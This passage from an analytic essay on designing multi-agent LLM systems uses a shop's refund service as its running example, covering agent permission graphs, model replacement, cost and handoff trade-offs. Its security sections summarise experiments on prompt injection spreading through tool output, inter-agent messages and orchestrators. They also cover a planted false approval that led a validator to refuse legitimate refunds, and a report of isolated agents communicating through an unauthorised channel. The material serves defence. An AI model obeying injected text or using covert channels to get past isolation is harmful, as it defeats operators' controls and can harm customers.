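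Parisel proposes drawing a graph of the agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided the connection is more serious than a threshold the company sets. An agent's available actions then include those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. Messages create arrows in both directions because a reply can influence the agent that asked. The proposal is theoretical and overstates the danger, since an agent that can influence another can't necessarily control it. But the shop could use it before building anything, because drawing the graph requires only the planned permissions and connections.

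Such a graph would be misleading if it left out a channel. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents in that summer's attack on Hugging Face had communicated through an unauthorised channel.

### What experiments with compromised agents found

Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts stops many attacks. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tried 22,899 malicious texts on a single agent, and 649 worked. When the experimenters gave reading and sending email to separate agents, only two of the 649 still worked, and none worked when the second agent received fixed fields instead of the original email. But these 649 texts had been chosen because they worked on the single agent, and an attacker who knew about the second agent could write a text aimed at both.

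*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested attacks that travel between agents. Paul and Nandy built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and wrote 50 malicious texts for each of 14 routes into it. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted scope. The table gives success rates in percent for three groups of routes. They added each defence separately to a system that otherwise relied on instructions in the agents' prompts.

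| Defence | Text returned by tools | Messages from other agents | Manipulation of the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions only | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Tools limited by role | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Checks on text at every boundary | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Monitoring for unusual messages | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

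Limiting tools by role stopped agents from using tools that belonged to other roles. It made no difference to attacks through messages, presumably because those attacks misused tools the receiving agent was allowed to use. The exact rates deserve caution because Paul and Nandy used models from 2024, reported the highest rate among three of them, and didn't let attackers adapt to the defences. They also give an overall rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but their figures for the individual groups average about 3.2%.

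The improvement from signing messages is puzzling, because an agent that has followed a malicious instruction still has its key and can sign the harmful message. Paul and Nandy attribute the improvement to attackers being unable to forge signatures, but that explanation doesn't cover this case.

A second experiment separates the effect of a signature from that of a rule. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline with a researcher, a validator that reviews each task, and an executor that carries it out. They replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything. All the unsafe tasks ran when there were no further checks, but none ran once the executor required both a signed token and approval from ordinary code that compared the action with a written policy.

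When the attacker had the signing key, the token alone gave no protection, while the policy check alone stopped every unsafe action. Safin and colleagues got the same protection from a separate policy written without access to the test's answers. That policy agreed with the answers on all 60 tasks, which suggests that safe and unsafe actions were easier to tell apart in the test than they would be in a real business. A policy that accepts any refund below 100 euros wouldn't catch the lamp error.

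They also tested a working validator by planting a false approval in a document that the researcher retrieved. The validator never approved an unsafe task, but the false approval led it to refuse 49.1% of legitimate ones. Adding a model call that removed claims of earlier approval cut this to 7.4%. An attacker who can't steal money from the shop might therefore still be able to block honest customers' refunds.

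False information can also spread after the first message. *INFA-Guard* (2026) reports tests in which the success rate of one attack on agents running GPT-4o-mini rose from 27.3% after one round of messages to 38.3% after three. With the paper's own defence, the rate stayed at 6.1%.

### Mandatory rules outside the agents

SEAgent, a framework by Ji and colleagues, applies mandatory access control, an older idea from operating systems. An administrator sets rules about which information may influence which actions, and the programs that follow those rules can't change them. SEAgent labels the agents, tools and databases and traces how information moves between them, whereas CaMeL labels individual values.

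SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is private. It also labels agents by trustworthiness, and databases by trustworthiness and privacy. As the system runs, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for every message, tool call and result. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for a path that matches a rule, and then blocks the call, allows it or asks the user.

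One SEAgent rule blocks any path from an untrusted agent to a tool whose sensitivity is above "low", however many other agents lie between them. In the simulated home, the path ran from the search agent through the lock agent to the door. The lock agent was trustworthy and had permission to open the door, but SEAgent blocked the call because the request had started with the untrusted search agent.

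Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on several benchmarks. Lower percentages are better in the first two rows below, and higher percentages are better in the rest.

| Test | Measure | Unprotected system | SEAgent | Rules enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 39.1 | 0 | Yes |
| InjecAgent, poisoned databases | Successful attacks | 49.7 to 80.0 | 0 | Yes |
| API-Bank, one tool | Correct tool calls | 70.3 | 74.7 | Yes |
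| API-Bank, two tools | Correct tool calls | 79.3 | 71.3 | Yes |
| API-Bank, three or more tools | Correct tool calls | 63.4 | 67.9 | Yes |
| AWS travel tasks, nine agents | Goals achieved | 72.0 | 74.2 | No |
| AWS mortgage tasks, five agents | Goals achieved | 52.5 | 63.1 | No |

The results against attacks are strong, but they depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. They also come from tests of single agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputies, so their evidence on that problem is the front door case. The AWS tests used several agents, but with the labels and rules switched off. The improvement in those tests probably comes from SEAgent's memory component, which selects what each agent needs from earlier exchanges. So the tests don't show how often the rules would block legitimate work in a system with several agents.

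Another of SEAgent's rules would block every genuine refund, because it forbids any path from untrusted outside text to a sensitive action. Each refund follows such a path, from the inbox through the mail reader and the refund component to a payment. The same problem caused both false alarms in the API-Bank tests, where an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but the shop can't do that with emails from strangers. It would need a more specific rule that allows the path only if it passes through the code that checks tickets.

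SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, whereas ScopeGate would refuse the call. SEAgent starts a new graph for each round of work and brings back only the history that its memory component selects as relevant. Three refunds requested on three days could therefore appear in three separate graphs, so the shop would still need its running total.

### Separating the request from the approval

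Accountants have long required that one person request a payment and another approve it. This rule, called separation of duties, has the same purpose as the two keys in Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege. In the refund service, one component could propose the refund and another approve it, and the payment system would require both steps before paying.

The component making the request must have no control over the one that approves it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of an agent that can't take an action itself but can configure and launch another agent that can. An orchestrator that can start agents in any role could create its own approver. The shop should fix the approver's instructions and credentials in advance, and send it the original order directly rather than the requester's version.

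Even then, two components running the same base model are only weakly separated. Suppose each would wrongly accept 5% of false claims. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept 0.25% of them. If each is wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). A correlation of 0.5 raises the figure to about 2.6%, more than ten times as high. With a correlation of 1, the second component catches none of the first's mistakes.

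An attacker can make the correlation worse by trying different emails on her own copy of the model until she finds one that works, since the same email may then fool both components. Withholding the email from the approver would prevent this, but then the approver couldn't catch mistakes like the lamp refund.

A second call to the same model can still be useful if it has a different job. In the experiment by Safin and colleagues, the call that removed false approvals used the same model as the validator and caught 97.2% of them, but it was looking for one known kind of claim. With those claims removed, the validator still approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, and only the policy check stopped them from running.

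Using different models should help when their weaknesses differ. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied whether one of six coding agents could persuade the others to adopt and pass on an idea. A harmful idea about AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The experiment measured the spread of ideas, not the approval of payments, but it shows that a message can succeed with one model and fail with another.

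The second model also has to resist attacks well enough. In a test of 27 models summarised by Mellafe Zuvic, cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in 60.3% of attacks on average, against 18.9% for the developers' leading models. A shop that uses a cheap approver may get more mistakes, even if they differ from the first model's. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods.

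Ordinary code differs more from a model than another model does, because no wording in an email can make it ignore a limit. But code can't judge whether a description of damage is believable, so the shop still needs a model or a person for that. Code can also repeat a human mistake, so the developer who writes the mail reader's instructions should not also write the approval rule. If one developer writes both and assumes in each that every complaint concerns the whole order, the code will approve the 80-euro lamp refund every time.

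## Replacing one component without rebuilding the rest

The shop may want a second model so that its components don't all share one weakness, but sometimes it will have to change models because the company hosting one withdraws it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happens about once a year at Verint, which sells customer service software. In Design B, only the components that use the withdrawn model have to change, provided the others don't depend on its particular behaviour.

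### What a swap requires

Suppose the shop wants a cheaper model in the mail reader. The ticket is the interface, so its format and meaning both have to stay the same. By now the ticket holds an order number, a reason code, an amount and the number of items affected. Let's say it also has a one-line note, which only the reply writer sees, so that replies can mention the customer's problem. The shop needs a written description of the ticket that settles what the format leaves open, such as whether the amount includes delivery and what to enter when the email doesn't give an amount.

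The shop also needs saved emails paired with their correct tickets, to test the mail reader alone, a test of the whole service with a dummy payment system, and a way to restore the old version. For that, it should store the model's name, the instructions and the ticket format together under one version number. If it restores the old model but keeps the new instructions, it will be running a combination that nobody has tested.

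When Claude 3 Haiku neared retirement, Casey and colleagues replaced it in a Verint service that answers questions from a set of source documents and handles about 5.3 million chats a month. They first checked whether candidate models could produce the XML the service requires. They ruled out two open-weight models from OpenAI that couldn't follow the format consistently. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until the team added examples of correct output to its prompt.

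Next they compared the models on correctness, response times, use of stock phrases such as "according to", and how often each declined to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more correct answers than the old model but was too slow. The team chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where customers need file processing. Rewriting the prompt for Nova 2 Lite brought no clear improvement. The automatic grader passed an estimated 37.5% of wrong answers on the company's own questions, so the team graded a sample by hand and used it to correct the comparison.

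Verint's service is built around a single prompt, so none of this requires several agents, but dividing the work gives the shop a smaller job to test. A reusable test set also saves time on the next swap. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the first migration at the software company Tursio took a couple of months, and a structured procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. Tursio runs its tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, and adds to the test set whenever the existing workload exposes a new failure.

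### Equal scores, different mistakes

Suppose the old and new mail readers each fill in 291 of 300 test tickets correctly. If the two readers fail on entirely different emails, the swap would break nine cases that used to work.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how often this happens when a customer switches between versions of OpenAI's models. They asked each model the same 900 test questions 50 times, changing only the model's name. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

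| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better (%) | Questions reliably worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
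| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

Every upgrade made answers to some questions worse, even where the average rose. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so a routine job like reading refund emails would probably show fewer changes. The shop should still compare the two readers email by email, and run each email several times. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes.

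GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions, but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring allowed small differences in format. A person might not care about such differences, but code that expects a ticket in an exact format would reject one that deviates from it. The component test should therefore use the same parser as the live service.

### What the other components rely on

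Suppose the cheaper mail reader passes all of this. The order numbers, codes and amounts are right, and a person checking the notes finds them accurate. But the old model began every note with "Customer reports", as in "Customer reports cracked lamp base", while the new one just writes "Lamp base cracked". As a result, the reply writer now tells the customer, "We're sorry that we sent you a cracked lamp", which admits fault before anyone has looked at the lamp.

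A developer tuned the reply writer's instructions on old notes that always marked the claim as a claim, so nobody had to tell the reply writer to treat it as one. The model itself learned nothing from those notes, since a model doesn't change with use. The test of the whole service can catch the mistake only if it checks the wording of replies as well as the refunds. The best repair is to make the old habit part of the interface by requiring the note to say whether the shop has confirmed the damage.

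A small change in what one stage passes on can have large effects. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, gemma-3-12B, on mathematics problems solved in three stages, and measured how much accuracy it lost when the later stages saw only the previous stage's output and not the original problem. The loss was 4.5 percentage points when one stage's instruction asked for a prose restatement that kept the relationships between the quantities, and 36.5 points when it asked for a list of the quantities and the question. Asking for the relationships in the list as well cut the loss to 7.0 points. A list of correct numbers can leave out what the next stage needs, as the original lamp ticket did.

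Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, suggest that later stages adapt to an earlier stage's errors. In their four-stage retail agent, the first stage rewrote the customer's request, the next planned, a router then chose the tool, and the last wrote the reply. The router contributed most to the failures, but adding five worked corrections to its prompt made the agent worse with GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-32B and made almost no difference with Llama 4 Scout. The same kind of correction worked better in the first stage with all three models.

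Their explanation, that the later stages relied on the router's errors, is doubtful. If it were true, removing those errors should have made the results worse. Instead, replacing the router's choices with correct ones greatly improved the results for both models they tried, and using a stronger model in the router made no difference. The five corrections all came from severe mistakes in choosing a tool, and they may have biased the router's other choices. But the experiment shows that trying to repair the weakest component can make the whole system worse.

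Agents that store notes between runs have another hidden dependence, because the new model has to use the old model's notes. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing the new model on the old notes, completely rebuilding any index used to search them, and keeping the original history so that a future model can regenerate the notes from it.

Returning to the old component can also break things. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged how relevant documents were to a search. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. If the shop has rewritten the reply writer to suit the new notes, it has to restore the old reply writer too. A safer plan is to run both mail readers for a few weeks, compare their tickets, discard the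 new reader's, and only then switch.

### Managed Agents

Anthropic's Managed Agents is a good example of replaceable components because Anthropic first built it without them. The session log, harness and sandbox originally shared one container, so faults in different parts looked alike, and losing the container meant losing the session. Anthropic had also built the harness on the assumption that everything the model worked on was in the same container. Customers who wanted the agent to work inside a private network therefore had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

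Anthropic separated the three parts with a handful of function calls:

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a tool or sandbox and returns text |
| `provision({resources})` | Sets up a new sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
| `getSession(id)` | Fetches the session's log |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the log |
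| `getEvents()` | Reads a chosen part of the log |

The harness doesn't depend on what is behind `execute`, which could be a container, a phone or, in Anthropic's example, a Pokémon emulator. This follows Parnas's advice to hide the decisions that are likely to change. Anthropic expects that the best way to choose what goes into a model's context will change, so it leaves that choice to the harness and guarantees only that the log will remain available. Engineers can then remove parts of the harness that newer models no longer need, without changing stored sessions.

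The separation also made the service faster. The median wait for the first token fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%. These gains came from not starting unnecessary containers. Anthropic gives no figures for how much work it takes to replace a part or how often a replacement causes trouble.

The split also had drawbacks. In the single container, the model's file edits went straight to the operating system and nobody had to design boundaries between services. Working with several sandboxes is harder for the model than working in one, and Anthropic says its earlier models weren't capable of it. The interface also doesn't fix the meaning of the plain text that `execute` returns, so a new sandbox with differently worded error messages could still change what the model does next.

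All this modularity is in the infrastructure, and a single agent gets the full benefit. If the shop ran Design A on Managed Agents, it could freely replace the harness or the sandbox. But changing the model would affect all three of the service's jobs: reading email, deciding refunds and writing replies. Dividing the agent itself, as in Design B, also lets the shop change the model for only one of them.

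### Small models for narrow jobs

Being able to replace one component would save money if a small model could do a narrow job as well as a large one. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that it usually can. The paper defines a small model as one that runs on a consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Running a model with 7 billion parameters takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the time, energy and computation needed for one with 70 to 175 billion.

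Their main argument is that an agent uses only a small part of what a large model can do. The mail reader only reads complaints and fills in tickets, and its builder has already written long instructions to keep it from doing anything else. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a single task, can teach a small model to produce one format reliably and takes only a few hours of computing.

The paper proposes a gradual conversion. The builder records the agent's model calls, removes private data, and groups the calls into recurring tasks. The builder then fine-tunes a small model for each task on the recorded examples and retrains it as new data arrives. About 10,000 to 100,000 examples should be enough. At 500 refunds a day, the shop would take 20 to 200 days to collect them.

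Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could handle 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They judged this from what each system does, without swapping any models, so the figures are better read as guesses about where to try replacing large models with small ones.

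Belcak and colleagues also concede that a small model may not be cheaper in practice. A company that hosts a large model for thousands of customers can keep its machines busy, but a specialised model may sit idle. If the shop's mail reader needed two seconds per email, it would run for about 17 minutes a day, and the shop would also have to pay somebody to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues call this question open. For a service this small, the objection looks decisive unless a host offers a suitable small model and charges by use.

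### Where a team can afford a weak model

In a system with an orchestrator, using smaller models for the subagents is usually the best way to save money. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an orchestrator with three subagents, for web search, running code and reading files, using Qwen3 models of different sizes. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters scored 23.0% with subagents of either 1.7 billion or 8 billion parameters, and 23.6% with subagents of 32 billion.

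This was true only when the orchestrator reasoned in writing before acting. Without that reasoning, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. Żywot and colleagues conclude that such teams are limited by their orchestrator. But letting the smaller orchestrator reason helped more than moving to a 32-billion-parameter one, so reasoning seems to matter more than size.

The team with 8-billion-parameter models throughout also did about as well as a single 32-billion-parameter agent with direct access to the tools. With reasoning switched on in the orchestrator and the single agent, both scored 23.0% on GAIA. The team did better on competition mathematics, by 55.0% to 45.0%, and slightly worse on the other three tests. It took 7.9 seconds per question without reasoning and about 8.5 seconds with reasoning in the orchestrator, while the larger agent took 32.9 seconds. Some of that advantage may not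 come from splitting the system into components, because the team kept a compact summary of its progress while the single agent reread its whole history at every turn. All these scores are low by current standards, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

### Choosing a model for each component

Trying every combination of models soon becomes impractical. With ten candidate models, three components give 1,000 combinations and six give a million. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shortcut called LLMSelector. It takes one component at a time, tries each model in it, uses another language model to judge how well the component did, and keeps the best model. It repeats this until no single change helps.

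In one test, a first component had to find a task in a table of 200 entries and a second had to solve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right task but made mistakes in solving it because it treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the tasks perfectly but often found the wrong one. Using Claude to find the task and Gemini to solve it gave a perfect score. Across six tests, choosing models with LLMSelector improved accuracy by 5% to 70% over using the same model for every component. The table test was artificial, and newer models may have fewer such weaknesses to work around.

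LLMSelector's mathematical guarantee assumes that a better model in one component never makes another component worse. Chen and colleagues admit that this doesn't always hold, and the cracked lamp is a counterexample. A shop that uses such a method still needs to test the whole service.

LLMSelector selects models by accuracy, without considering price. *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses both to assign a model to each subtask. The cost of a call is n_in × p_in + n_out × p_out, where n is the number of tokens going in or out and p is the price per token. The length of an answer is hard to predict, so the method estimates only the share of tokens that will be input and compares the models' average prices for that mix. For the mail reader, which reads a long email and writes a short ticket, the input price matters most.

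### A weak model that asks for help

A builder can also give the main job to a cheap model and let it call an expensive one when it gets stuck. Cognition tried this with its fast coding model, SWE-1.5, which could call Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a tool. Yan reports that the pair closed only a small part of the quality gap between the models. SWE-1.5 was bad at detecting when it needed help and at writing useful requests.

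Cognition found several ways to improve how the main model consults a stronger one. Developers can require the main model to consult the stronger one at least once, or always in certain situations, such as when two sets of code changes conflict. The main model should send its full context, since a selection may leave out what matters, along with broad questions like "what should I do?" If the stronger model lacks information, it should name the file the main model needs to read before consulting it again, because otherwise it tends to invent a theory.

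The arrangement began to show benefits with SWE-1.6, a better main model, though Yan says it still falls short of what Cognition wants. It worked well when both models were among the strongest available, with Claude and GPT models consulting each other depending on which was better at a task such as debugging or writing tests. Yan gives no success rates or costs for any of these trials.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* describes the same design with better results. Its mid-sized model, Sonnet, did the work and could ask the larger Opus for advice. The pair scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone on a multilingual coding benchmark and cost 11.9% less per task, presumably because good advice saved Sonnet enough wasted steps to cover the cost of consulting Opus. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they fit Cognition's experience that the main model must already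 be fairly strong.

### When one strong model is cheaper

A model's listed price is a poor guide to the cost of a job, because a cheap model may need more tokens or more attempts. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) uses a better measure, the total bill divided by the number of correct answers.

In recent comparisons of whole runs, a stronger model's efficiency sometimes makes up for its higher price, but often it doesn't. In *RehearsalBench* (2026), models planned changes to a company. Gemini Flash cost $2.49 per run and OpenAI's stronger Sol cost $2.47, but Gemini Flash's plans added almost no value, so Sol was clearly the better buy. However, Sol came close to the value of OpenAI's flagship, Astra, at about a sixth of the cost, and DeepSeek reached about 77% of Astra's value for $0.46 a run. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), the cheapest configuration read 2.6 times as many tokens as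 Astra on its medium setting but cost about 2% as much.

For the refund service, the cost of mistakes matters more than either. Suppose the strong model costs 1 cent per email and the cheap one 0.1 cents, and a wrong ticket costs the shop 40 euros on average. The swap saves 0.9 cents per email, so it saves money overall only if the cheap model makes fewer than one extra mistake in about 4,400 emails. A test on 300 emails can't detect a difference that small. At 500 emails a day, the swap would save about 1,640 euros a year, and two weeks of an engineer's time could easily cost that much. At Verint's volume of 5.3 million chats a month, the same saving per message would be about 47,700 euros a month, enough to pay for much larger tests.

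## What each handoff costs and where to draw the boundaries

A cheap model in one component saves the shop nothing if the next component misreads its output. Information can go missing at every boundary in Design B, as the number of broken lamps did. But each component also has less irrelevant text in its context, which helps because models tend to make more mistakes as their context grows. Whether dividing the work makes a system more accurate depends largely on which effect is bigger.

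### When a fresh context is worth a handoff

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) turns this trade-off into a formula. It treats a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. A step that fails with probability e has a loss of g = −log(1 − e). The losses add up to G, and the task succeeds with probability exp(−G). A small loss is almost equal to the failure rate, so a loss of 0.02 means about 2% of attempts fail.

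A single agent carries everything it has read into the next step, so its loss per step keeps growing. A fresh agent starts with a short context but works from a summary, which may leave out something it needs. The handoff loss, h, is the extra loss from having the summary instead of the full history, excluding any effect of the shorter context.

Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The task description takes up 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes up 300. With c tokens in the context, the loss per step is g = 0.002 + 0.000005c. Each handoff adds a loss of h = 0.02, and writing the summary adds none. Anchan and Sen chose these values to be plausible and did not measure them. With these values, a single agent's chance of getting a transaction wrong is about 1% at the start, 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth.

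For ten transactions, the single agent's losses add up to 0.18, which gives a success rate of exp(−0.18), or about 84%. If a new agent takes over after every transaction, the first agent has a loss of 0.009, and each of the other nine has a loss of 0.0105 for the transaction and 0.02 for the handoff. These losses add up to 0.2835, which gives a success rate of 75%. The table extends this arithmetic to longer ledgers and to agents that handle five transactions each.

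| Transactions | One agent | New agent for every transaction | New agent for every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

With a new agent for every transaction, the split system starts to outperform the single agent at 22 transactions. This crossover is the first whole number above 2(h + λs)/(λk), which equals 21.5 here, where λ is the slope of the loss, k is the number of tokens added per step and s is the length of the summary.

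Changing agents after every transaction adds far more handoffs than the task needs. For a long ledger, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), or 4.5 in this example. Agents that handle five transactions each beat the single agent even on a ledger of eight. A builder who tried one agent per step on a ten-step task would see the split system do worse than a single agent, and might wrongly conclude that no split would help.

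The crossover also depends on the model. The following figures use the same formula but go beyond the paper's own example. If a better model halves the slope, so that long contexts do half as much harm, the crossover moves from 22 transactions to 42. If the model also halves the handoff loss, the crossover returns to 22, although both systems now complete about 70% of ledgers of that length instead of 52%. A better model therefore favours the single agent only if its use of long contexts improves faster than its writing and reading of summaries. If context length did no harm, handoffs would only add losses, and a single agent would do better at every length.

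The size of each step matters as much as the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, as a web page easily can, the crossover falls to five steps. This makes it hard to say which side of the crossover deployed systems are on. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployments in depth. It found that 68% of production agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Agents with such short runs and small tool results would probably gain little accuracy from a split. Some teams will have lengthened their agents' runs since the survey.

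### The formula against a real ledger

Anchan and Sen tested their model on a harder ledger with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Some transactions in this ledger refer to earlier ones only by number. For example, one entry may set money aside and another release it three to twelve steps later without repeating the amount. The agent has to find that amount in its context or in the note from the previous agent. In the split system, a new agent took over after every five transactions, with a note that gave the balance, the sums still set aside and the last twelve transactions.

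They first measured the single agent's failure rate, which rose from 2.7% in contexts below 2,000 tokens to 71% in contexts above 36,000. They then measured the handoff loss by running the same transactions twice, once from the full history and once from a note. From these two measurements, they calculated when the split system should overtake the single agent, which was at ten transactions, and how often each system should succeed on longer ledgers. The table gives the percentage of 100 ledgers in which every transaction, excluding percentage fees, was right and every note carried the balance forward correctly.

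| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 50 | 61 | 69 |
| 50 | 1 | 6 | 27 | 24 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

The split system also got the final balance exactly right more often, by 64% to 49% on the shortest ledgers and 10% to 0% on the longest.

The predictions are close, but all three lengths lie beyond the predicted crossover, so the experiment did not test whether the single agent wins on short ledgers. The crossover is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27 transactions. Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis after the runs finished, so the predictions are less impressive than a forecast made in advance. The experiment covers one task and one small model at a low reasoning setting, and a stronger model might lose much less accuracy as its context grows.

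An earlier trial with the same model shows that the answer can depend on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before short arithmetic problems. The model's error rate barely changed, from 5.5% at the shortest length to 6% at the longest. But an instruction at the top of the context told the model to put its answer on a separate line, and it increasingly left that line out, from never at the shortest length to 25.5% of cases at the longest. The right number was usually elsewhere in the response, but a strict parser would reject all of these cases. Repeating the instruction next to the problem might have fixed this without a second agent, but nobody tested that.

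### Why a handoff can only lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to prefer one agent. It rests on the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M a message that one agent writes from C for another. Since the message comes entirely from the context, it can't hold more information about the answer than the context does:

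I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The best possible agent with the full context is at least as accurate as the best possible agent with only the message, because the agent with the full context could write the same message to itself, ignore everything else and answer in the same way.

The lamp refund fits this argument, because the email mentioned one broken lamp and the ticket didn't. But the theorem assumes the best possible use of each text, and Tran and Kiela state that it requires "perfect context utilization". A real model may overlook a line among 40,000 tokens that it would have noticed in a 300-token summary. The theorem also assumes that the message contains nothing from outside the single agent's context. A subagent that searches the web can add new information, although a single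 agent with the same tool could run the same search.

Tran and Kiela then compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, giving each the same limit on reasoning tokens. They used four models and two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for the single agent and two of the multi-agent designs, a chain and a debate. In the chain, a planner divides the question into steps, a separate agent works on each, and another combines the results. In the debate, two agents answer independently and criticise each other before another agent gives the final answer.

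| Reasoning tokens | One agent | Chain of agents | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

A hundred tokens are too few for useful reasoning in any design. With 1,000 or more, the chain stays about four points behind the single agent. The chain passes messages and differs from the single agent in little else, so this is good evidence that passing messages hurts performance. The debate almost catches up with the single agent, so the results don't show that every multi-agent design is worse.

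The results are more mixed on individual questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 of the 1,175 questions that the chain got wrong, while the chain correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The chain considered about twice as many names and places. This sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed, but it also led the chain away from the question.

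When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context's tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the chain, but at 70% the chain was clearly ahead. Adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic never put the chain ahead. This suggests that a split helps when a model can no longer tell relevant text from misleading text, but not when the context is only somewhat longer. The experiments used only text questions and no tools, so they don't cover agents whose context fills up with tool results over many steps.

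### A million steps without a mistake

MAKER is the most extreme case of successful splitting. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They used 20 disks, which requires at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests they cite, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as disks were added.

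MAKER gives every move to a new agent, which sees only what it needs for that move. It asks the model for the move repeatedly, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces errors to about one per million moves, but the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake would still be only about 34%. A lead of four votes raises that chance to about 99%. MAKER also discards answers with warning signs such as a broken format, since a model that gets the format wrong may have got the move wrong too.

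This arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent. If the model tends to choose the wrong move in some position, sampling it more often makes that move more likely to win. An approver that runs on the same model as the component it checks has the same weakness.

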